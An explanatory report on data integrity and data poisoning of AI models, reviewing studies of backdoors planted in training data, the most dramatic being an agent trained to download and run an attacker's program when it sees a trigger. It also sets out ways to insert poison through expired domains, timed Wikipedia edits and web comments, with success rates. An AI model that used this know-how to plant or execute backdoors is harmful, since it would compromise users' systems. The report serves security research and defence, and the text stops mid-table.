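# Data integrity as a national security concern in economies that rely on AI

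## What data integrity means for AI systems

Data integrity means that data are authentic, complete and altered only by those entitled to alter them. It is one of the three properties that information security aims to protect, along with confidentiality and availability, and a pharmacy can lose each of them separately. If a clerk reads a neighbour's prescription out of curiosity, the pharmacy has lost confidentiality, though every record is still correct. If someone changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 without authorization, the record has lost its integrity, and the pharmacist may not notice. If the computer fails and nobody can open the file, the pharmacy has lost availability.

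The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines *integrity*, in wording taken from US law, as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The word "improper" suits AI less well than it suits a pharmacy, where only a few people may change a record. Many AI systems learn from the public web, where the owner of a page may write anything on it, so a page can be false without anyone having improperly modified it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), other US agencies and partners in three allied countries, uses a wider definition from the US intelligence community, in which integrity also depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and what anyone has done to them since. Data that fail this test are contaminated, meaning false, corrupted or tampered with, by accident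 or on purpose.

### The path of data through an AI system

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. What it has learned is stored in adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights), which determine its predictions. During training, the model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. The text used in this process is called training data. Operational data are what the finished system reads when it answers or acts.

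Most developers do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step. The companies with the strongest models may do things differently, but Olmo 3 uses largely the same data sources as other open models.

The first step is collection. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is the source of most large text training sets. The archive keeps growing, and according to Common Crawl, the November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the June crawl covered 33.6 million registered domains and 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Anyone who runs one of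 those sites, or can post on one, can add text to the archive. Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens in the final Olmo 3 mix. Another 6.89% was program code from GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can publish code, and just 0.04% came from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

Next, filters removed most of this. Automatic rules dropped pages that were on blocklisted spam and adult sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut these to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each remaining document for quality by how closely it resembled collections of good explanations and chatbot conversations. The team discarded low-scoring text and repeated the best several times. About one in eighty of the documents collected ended up in the training mix.

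At this point, only the developer's staff and the people who supply their blocklists and tools can write to the data. Outsiders can still write text that gets through the filters, because none of these filters checks whether a document is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad material to web crawlers, and ran the output through copies of real filtering pipelines. A pipeline for general web text kept only 3.0% of the pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. A pipeline for program code kept 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain, which looks like ordinary code, although an audit found defects in about two thirds of the code it examined.

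Pretraining, the first and largest stage, ran through 5.93 trillion tokens of the filtered mix. A shorter stage followed with about 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Once training is running, the public cannot add data, but an employee or an intruder with access to the developer's machines could.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, using far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the amount at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining total. The model learns to imitate example answers, and it learns preferences from pairs of better and worse answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs. About one example in seven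 comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, so ordinary users helped write the training data. Dataset publishers wrote other parts, and developers generated some with other AI models. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), considers these smaller sets easier to influence than the pretraining data.

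After release, a model's parameters stay fixed until the developer trains it again, but new data keep coming in. Many systems use retrieval, which means they look up documents when answering and give them to the model to read. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how models have gone from producing text to calling tools and carrying out operations, and count more than 10,000 public servers for one standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. The sources of data at this stage include email senders, web page authors, news agencies and whoever controls a sensor. Contamination works faster here than in training, because a false document can change an answer or an action on the day somebody posts it.

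### Poisoning and accident

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, skew its answers on one subject, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might read every road sign correctly unless the sign carries a certain sticker, which acts as the trigger.

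Much contamination is unintentional. If a clerk files a scan with a tumour under "healthy", the model learns the same error as if an attacker had mislabelled it. A supplier may switch a distance field from miles to kilometres without telling anyone. Data also go out of date. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with web pages from no later than 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The NSA guidance offers a rule of thumb that a gradual decline in model performance suggests natural change in the incoming data, while an abrupt decline suggests tampering. This may work for crude sabotage, but it would miss a backdoor, which causes no decline until someone uses the trigger.

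AI itself may be the largest source of unplanned contamination. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages, that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, almost twice the earlier pace. It ranges from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on sites that few others link to. A page that AI has edited may still be accurate, so these figures measure exposure to AI text rather than damage from it. The estimates are statistically corrected for errors in the detection software, which makes them sound for the web as a whole, but the software cannot reliably classify any single page.

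Researchers dispute whether such text harms the models that learn from it. They fear model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the simplest case, in which someone fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, discards the old data and repeats the process. The spread shrinks towards zero, so rare cases vanish, and the average drifts. *Context Collapse* (2026) collects the alarming results, including a proof that even 0.1% of machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues counter that 28 papers used eight definitions of collapse, and that many of the prominent ones assume developers delete all earlier data at every round, which developers do not do. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved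 that under standard statistical assumptions a model can stay accurate when machine-written data accumulate alongside the originals, even as the real share approaches zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast. The largest experiment also had mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that a mixture of one third machine-rephrased web text and two thirds natural text could speed up training five to ten times. Mixtures that included textbook-style text written from scratch by a model showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The experiment covered only one generation of models. General collapse looks unlikely on this evidence, but the loss of rare cases remains a real risk. Developers cannot simply filter out machine-written text because,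 as *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) notes, reliable detection is still an open problem.

### Why altered data are harder to find than altered code

When an attacker alters a program, a programmer can find the changed line by comparing the file with an earlier version, and security tools do much of this automatically. The effect of a poisoned training document can't be located this way, because the document shifts a great many of the model's parameters by tiny amounts, and later documents shift the same parameters again. By the end of training, the 32 billion parameters in the larger Olmo 3 model reflect the combined effects of almost four billion documents, and no parameter can be attributed to a single document. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI models, says that poisoned examples can bias a model while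 leaving "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

An investigator can instead test how the model behaves. But Hershkovitz explains that a well-designed attack preserves the model's accuracy on clean test data, so a poisoned model can pass its evaluation. A tester who does not know the trigger would have to find it by chance.

The other option is to search the training data, but buyers usually do not have it, and even the developer is unlikely to find the false documents. Researchers at Anthropic planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, which would be one in every 15 million in a collection the size of Olmo 3's. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, changes if the file changes, so it can prove that a dataset has not changed since publication. It will still match if the false documents were already in the dataset when it was published.

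### Why states took an interest

Governments now depend on AI systems in their daily work. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department's AI buying grew sharply in the year to August 2023, when the potential value of its AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. In business, the clearest figures are for software. Major technology companies had reported that AI generated 25–30% of their new code, but that figure is out of date. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own contributions in December 2025.

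Heavy use of AI becomes a security matter when a hostile state can exploit it. Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning gives such a state a capability that its older methods lack. A conventional cyberattack usually requires access to a protected system, and propaganda has to reach people and persuade them. A poisoner may only need to leave material where future AI systems are likely to collect it, and an official who later reads a slanted summary may never see the original material. The official's government may control neither the data nor the model, and several of its departments may rely on the same model.

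It is much less clear how often this has happened. The memorandum, which Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported, says poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but also says that attacks on the training stages of language models in use remain largely theoretical. Two of its four leading examples are demonstrations by researchers. This is decent evidence that poisoning is possible, but rather weak evidence that states are already doing it.

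Hershkovitz pictures an AI system as a three-storey building, with the data at the bottom, the algorithm that learns from them in the middle, and the application, where people act on the output, at the top. Contamination in the data may first become visible in the application, as a wrong recommendation to someone who has no access to the data or the algorithm.

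## Backdoors planted in training data

Most of what researchers know about backdoors in language models comes from models that they poisoned themselves. They choose a trigger and a behaviour, write documents that connect the two, add the documents to the training data and test the finished model with and without the trigger. Two of these experiments are the most relevant to how much poisoned data an attacker would need. In 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic built agents that ran an attacker's command in response to a trigger, which took much more poisoned data.

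### Why attackers seemed to need a fixed share

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of all training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could supply 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots with clean post-training data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the chatbots produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions or favour a false answer, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive post-training. The gibberish attack lasted even when poisoned data made up 0.001% of the total.

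If attackers do need a fixed share of the training data, large models are safer than small ones because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 260 billion for a 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needs 0.1% would have to supply 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one. For Olmo 3's pretraining data, the same share is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length used in the 2025 experiment, which would be hard to publish unnoticed.

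### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

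Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They could not have detected a backdoor that removes safety refusals at that stage, because a model without post-training does not refuse anything yet.

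The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text is noticeably degraded at that point. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

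The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In charts Anthropic published with its account of the study, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. The charts also show that output from the two largest began to break down after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may be why 100 were not enough.

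### Number against share

Twenty times as much clean text does not dilute the effect of the poisoned documents. Almost no clean document contains the trigger, so the clean text does little to make the model unlearn its response to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean data.

The team also continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, while varying the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch, which is the group of texts a model processes before the training program adjusts its parameters. The team suspects that success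 depends on the number of separate adjustments that involve poison.

They found the same pattern in post-training. Using OpenAI's public service for customizing models, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time. They fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the total number of examples and *p* the number of poisoned ones:

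attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*p*)

As *p* grows, the exponent 0.9^*p* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Dataset size has very little effect. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The formula for the Pythia pretraining runs does not contain *n*. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same points, so it would be unwise to extrapolate these far beyond the sizes tested.

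An independent test supports the general rule but puts the number of poisoned examples needed much higher. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a version of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to test a backdoor that affects how the model calls outside tools. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but often learned it from about 1,000 or more. The runs also showed that clean data can help the attacker, because a model trained on too little of it starts to misbehave without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to catch.

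An attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples carried the poison. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose these examples at random, so they may underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve. The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one simple behaviour and one way of writing the documents, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a safety threshold.

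### From gibberish to commands

The 2025 experiment was open to three objections. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The models had only been through pretraining, and post-training might remove the backdoor before customers used them. And the models could only write text, not take actions as an agent can. Some evidence supported the second objection. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of correct behaviour, as a rough imitation of safety training, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

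Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed all three in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by typing commands into a computer. This post-training used only clean data and followed the structure of the Olmo 3 recipe. The models trained on about 150,000 example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a program could check. The hypothetical attacker could only add text to the pretraining data.

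The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. This is about as serious as a backdoor can be, because the attacker can decide later what the victim's computer will do by replacing the program on the server.

The team tried two triggers. One was a short string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. That company's computers would supply such a path during normal work, so the attacker would not have to deliver anything. The file path trigger worked equally well on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

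The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were transcripts of an assistant responding to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as fact. The technical texts worked far better. With the company-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% after the technical texts and 3.2% after the transcripts. The team attributes this to clean post-training overwriting an imitated response more easily than a belief. The result makes filtering the data harder, since a change log looks much less suspicious than a transcript of an attack.

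The table gives the results for the factual texts at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Company path: at least one success in 32 tries | Company path: single try | Rare characters: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare characters: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
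| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of about 1,000 test requests for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The team argues that this measure suits a product that will encounter the trigger many times, because the attacker only has to succeed once. The success rate for a single attempt, given in the paper's appendix, was 50.9%, and it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% between training runs.

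If every request had the same 1.8% chance of setting off the rare-character backdoor on each try, about 44% of requests would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests or in the more vulnerable training runs.

The two triggers were tested on different kinds of requests, which may explain some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5%. The requests containing a company path were about setting up computers, a job in which downloading and running a script is fairly normal. For the rare-character test, the team used unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The reported controls also did not include setup requests with another company's path, so it is hard to say how much of the 92.7% depends on the specific company name.

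Still, the experiment answers the main objections to the 2025 study, because the behaviour was harmful, the models were agents, and the backdoor survived a realistic series of post-training stages. In the largest model with the company-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before post-training it had averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The model learned that format through post-training on clean data, which made the backdoor usable.

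### How little poison was enough

Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents at the average length of 200 tokens. Because that is a lot, Hu and colleagues trained the largest model again with less poison, using the rare-character trigger. At 0.1%, the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of requests. The figure fell to 0.8% at 0.01% poison and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. Less poison should not work better, and the team attributes the small rise to chance because they could do only one training run at each level.

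At the lowest level, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, the model was trained on about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 that made models produce gibberish in the 2025 experiment. But the effect was much weaker. The command appeared for about 14 in 1,000 requests (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 single tries. It never appeared when the team removed the trigger from the same requests, so the backdoor was probably real, but this is weak evidence from one model.

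In five further runs, reported in the appendix but not in the paper's summary, the team used exactly 250 poisoned documents. The runs covered all three model sizes, and none of the resulting agents produced the command. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were about eight times as long. Neither experiment tested the effect of the number of documents separately from that of the amount of text in them. Anthropic remarks that an attacker with one guaranteed page "could always simply make the webpage bigger", which assumes that the amount of text is what matters. If the number of separate adjustments matters instead, as the Pythia runs suggested, a longer page would help much less.

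In the 2025 study, 250 documents were enough to produce a trivial behaviour. A dangerous behaviour worked reliably in the 2026 study with about 2,000 times as many, so neither experiment shows that 250 documents can hijack an agent.

It is also unclear whether the constant-number rule holds for commands. The main runs of the 2026 study cannot settle this, because every model read the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so the number and share of poisoned documents were both fixed. Some appendix runs bear on the question, but their results are confusing. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest, which had also read the most clean text. Under a constant-number rule, these rates should be similar or rise with model size. However, each rate comes from a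 single run, and even identical settings gave very different results in this study.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, about 500,000 would threaten a model trained on a collection the size of Olmo 3's. The attacker would need about 30 million if success depends instead on their share of the training data.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

Developers judge a new model mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In the 2026 study, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a test of command-line skill, the poisoned agents got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one. Souly and colleagues compared their poisoned Pythia model with the original on seven benchmarks, and no score differed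 by more than about one percentage point.

This is expected because benchmark questions do not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues also gave the poisoned agents 300 ordinary requests, and no agent produced the command. On trigger-free versions of the rare-character requests, the agents produced it in at most 0.06% of tries. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without the trigger.

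Guessing a backdoor's trigger is hopeless if it could be anything. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion three-token strings. The search is even harder with agents because, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a trigger may depend on which tools an agent has or on something that built up over several turns of a conversation. Testing the same model in a chat window would not reveal such a backdoor.

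### How general damage grows

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, and here the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage and left backdoor success aside. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing gibberish or language-switching poison, and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

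damage ≈ *C* × (share of poison)^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Under standard theory, *a* should be 2. Training on clean data brings a model's parameters to a point where error is lowest. A small amount of poison shifts them from that point by a distance proportional to the share of poison, and error near the point rises with the square of the distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage, so small amounts would hardly matter.

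The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. To explain this, the team solved a much simpler statistical model in which rare, extreme examples carry a lot of the information. Its exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each thing to be learned, because plenty of clean data dilutes the poison, while a few clean examples can't outweigh a single poisoned one. In one case, the exponent was 1 with plenty of clean data, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would also cut the damage to a hundredth. With little clean data, the exponent was 0.5, and the same cut would reduce the damage only to a tenth.

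This means small amounts of poison harm general quality more than the standard theory implies. It also helps explain why quality is a poor warning sign for backdoors. Adding clean text can dilute general damage, but it does not remove a backdoor of the kind in the 2025 study. The link to real language models is still tentative. The theorists proved their results only for the simplified model, and they warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares of poison.

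### What nobody has tested

The largest model had 13 billion parameters in the 2025 study and 4 billion in the 2026 study, and the leading companies' models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect those to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in their main runs, but three sizes are weak evidence about models so much larger. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors in models of up to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and success. A backdoor that slanted the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed at 7 and 70 billion, while one that caused wrong classifications worked well at 70 billion.

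Commercial training also includes steps that the experiments left out. Many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, finish pretraining on carefully selected text. Nobody knows whether a backdoor would survive this stage, though Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened theirs. The planted behaviours were also all simple. It is easier to produce an agent that repeats one memorized command than one that puts a different, subtle flaw into each program it writes. Hu and colleagues consider the second kind of agent particularly worrying but did not test it.

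The biggest gap in both teams' work is that they put the poison directly into the training data, so it did not have to get past a developer's filters. Anthropic argues that attackers mostly struggle with this step, and that knowing the required number of documents helps them little. It describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their documents first, and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Defenders do have that advantage in timing, but inspection only helps if they can recognize the poison. In the 2026 study, the most effective documents looked like routine technical writing. A filter would have had to remove 99.5% of them to reduce 500,000 to 2,500, and even 2,500 left a trace of the backdoor.

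Defending against a backdoor is easier for the company that runs an agent than for the one that filters its training data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to issue a harmful command, and software can check commands before they run or ask a person to approve the risky ones. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence because no developer can guarantee clean data. It also limits the damage from undiscovered backdoors. Matsuoka notes that an agent without permission to change protected files can't delete them, whatever its training data contained. In a review of evidence up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case of a hidden instruction lying dormant in widely used agents and then triggering coordinated destruction.

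## How false text enters training data and changes what models say

To plant a backdoor outside a laboratory, an attacker would first have to get poisoned data into a developer's training set. In hundreds of papers on poisoning, researchers simply assumed that the attacker could do this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two methods that would have worked on widely used datasets.

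### Expired domains and timed edits

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses rather than image files. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Developers download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the list came out, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain name can put a different image at the listed address without changing the list.

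The team checked ten such datasets for domains that had expired and were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

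The researchers bought some of the domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They returned an error to every visitor and logged the requests, and in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the effect of poisoning only on their own copy of LAION-400M, where they swapped 1,000 images and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, more than 90% of attempts made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent.

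The other method uses Wikipedia. Editors undo about half of all malicious edits within five minutes. But developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia published twice a month when the team studied them, and a false sentence captured in a snapshot stays there even if editors later remove it from the site. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the team could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of reversed edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures the team estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. Editing limits and bans would prevent an attack on that scale, but an attacker interested in one subject would need to edit far fewer articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

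Checksums were a fairly simple remedy for the expired domains. The publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added them for the images, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to discard any image whose checksum has changed. This option also discards a lot of harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no checksums.

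The team suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and add the corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. A day's delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues edited no articles and served no false images, although Hershkovitz counts these attacks as a real-world case. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone else had used expired domains, and found only a domain reseller showing advertisements.

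### Comment fields

Wikipedia supplies only a tiny part of modern training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a much bigger target, the comment sections where strangers can add text to a page they do not own. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen web page would put poison into the training data:

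chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that survive filtering

To get the first number, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. The second number depends on the program that extracts readable text from a page's code and discards menus and other clutter. The team replaced real comments in their stored copies with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% remained after extraction. They then ran the pages through the Olmo 3 filters, where 28.8% passed the general rules on length, repetition and blocked sites. Of these, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of what remained passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all the filters.

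0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training data, the number that planted a backdoor in the 2025 experiment, would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Most of these attempts would land on pages with no comment section, which a program could skip, so the attacker would post only about 6,400 comments.

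The real number is probably higher. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account, and an attacker limited to those would have to go through more than 800,000 pages. Graf and colleagues tested posting on their own installation of WordPress, a common program for running websites, because posting on real websites would have been unethical. Their estimate therefore leaves out the effect of moderators and many spam filters. Removing duplicates made no difference in their sample, since a small sample contains few duplicates, but when the Olmo team built its collection, that step removed three quarters of the documents that reached it.

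Comments are also much shorter than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50. It is still an open question whether the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents. If it does, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments to survive and would have to post more than 200,000. Spammers with automated tools can post that many, so the attack remains practical, but it takes more work than the headline figure implies.

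As Graf and colleagues point out, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in the collection behind Olmo 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments, or about 75 million pages in the November 2026 crawl.

Buying advertisements does not work as a way to get false text into training data, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. When the team opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame, whose content does not become part of the page's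 text. None of the readable text came from an advertiser; it was either Google's own suggested links or stray program code.

Website owners could block much of the false text that enters through comments by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there would help a great deal. AI developers could also remove comments before training, or compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. They have a stronger reason to act than bloggers, who suffer no harm when a model learns from a false comment.

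### What filtering and rewriting remove

In the comment study, whether a page passed the filters depended mostly on the text around the comment. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Having GPT-4.1 revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve the pass rate. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality classifier's minimum.

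Rules about form are also easy to satisfy, by accident or on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that a trivial change in punctuation raised the share of crawler-trap pages that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. The paper also tested whether language models could do the checking that the rules cannot. Three human reviewers and six models, all given the same instructions, looked for false claims and faulty code in the output of a poisoning tool. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the humans scored 0.92 with one another. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the humans, which is too low to rely on them to filter billions of documents.

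Graf and colleagues also tested whether poison survives when a developer uses a model to rephrase web pages before training. They put four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and an attack that needs a sentence repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. In text meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

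Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording but keep the meaning, so it destroys triggers made of odd strings and leaves most false statements intact. It may also help the attacker by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose. The study did not test triggers made of ordinary text, such as the company file path that worked well in the 2026 backdoor experiment. These might survive paraphrasing better than rare strings do.

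### How far a slanted comment shifts a model

Planting text in training data helps an attacker only if it changes what the model says. Graf and colleagues wrote questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and later gave the models clean post-training on chat and safety examples. To measure the slant, they compared the probability a model assigned to a sentence favouring the promoted company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model assigned the higher probability to the sentence favouring the promoted company slightly more than half the time.

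The table shows by how many percentage points the poison raised that preference, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before post-training | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before post-training | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
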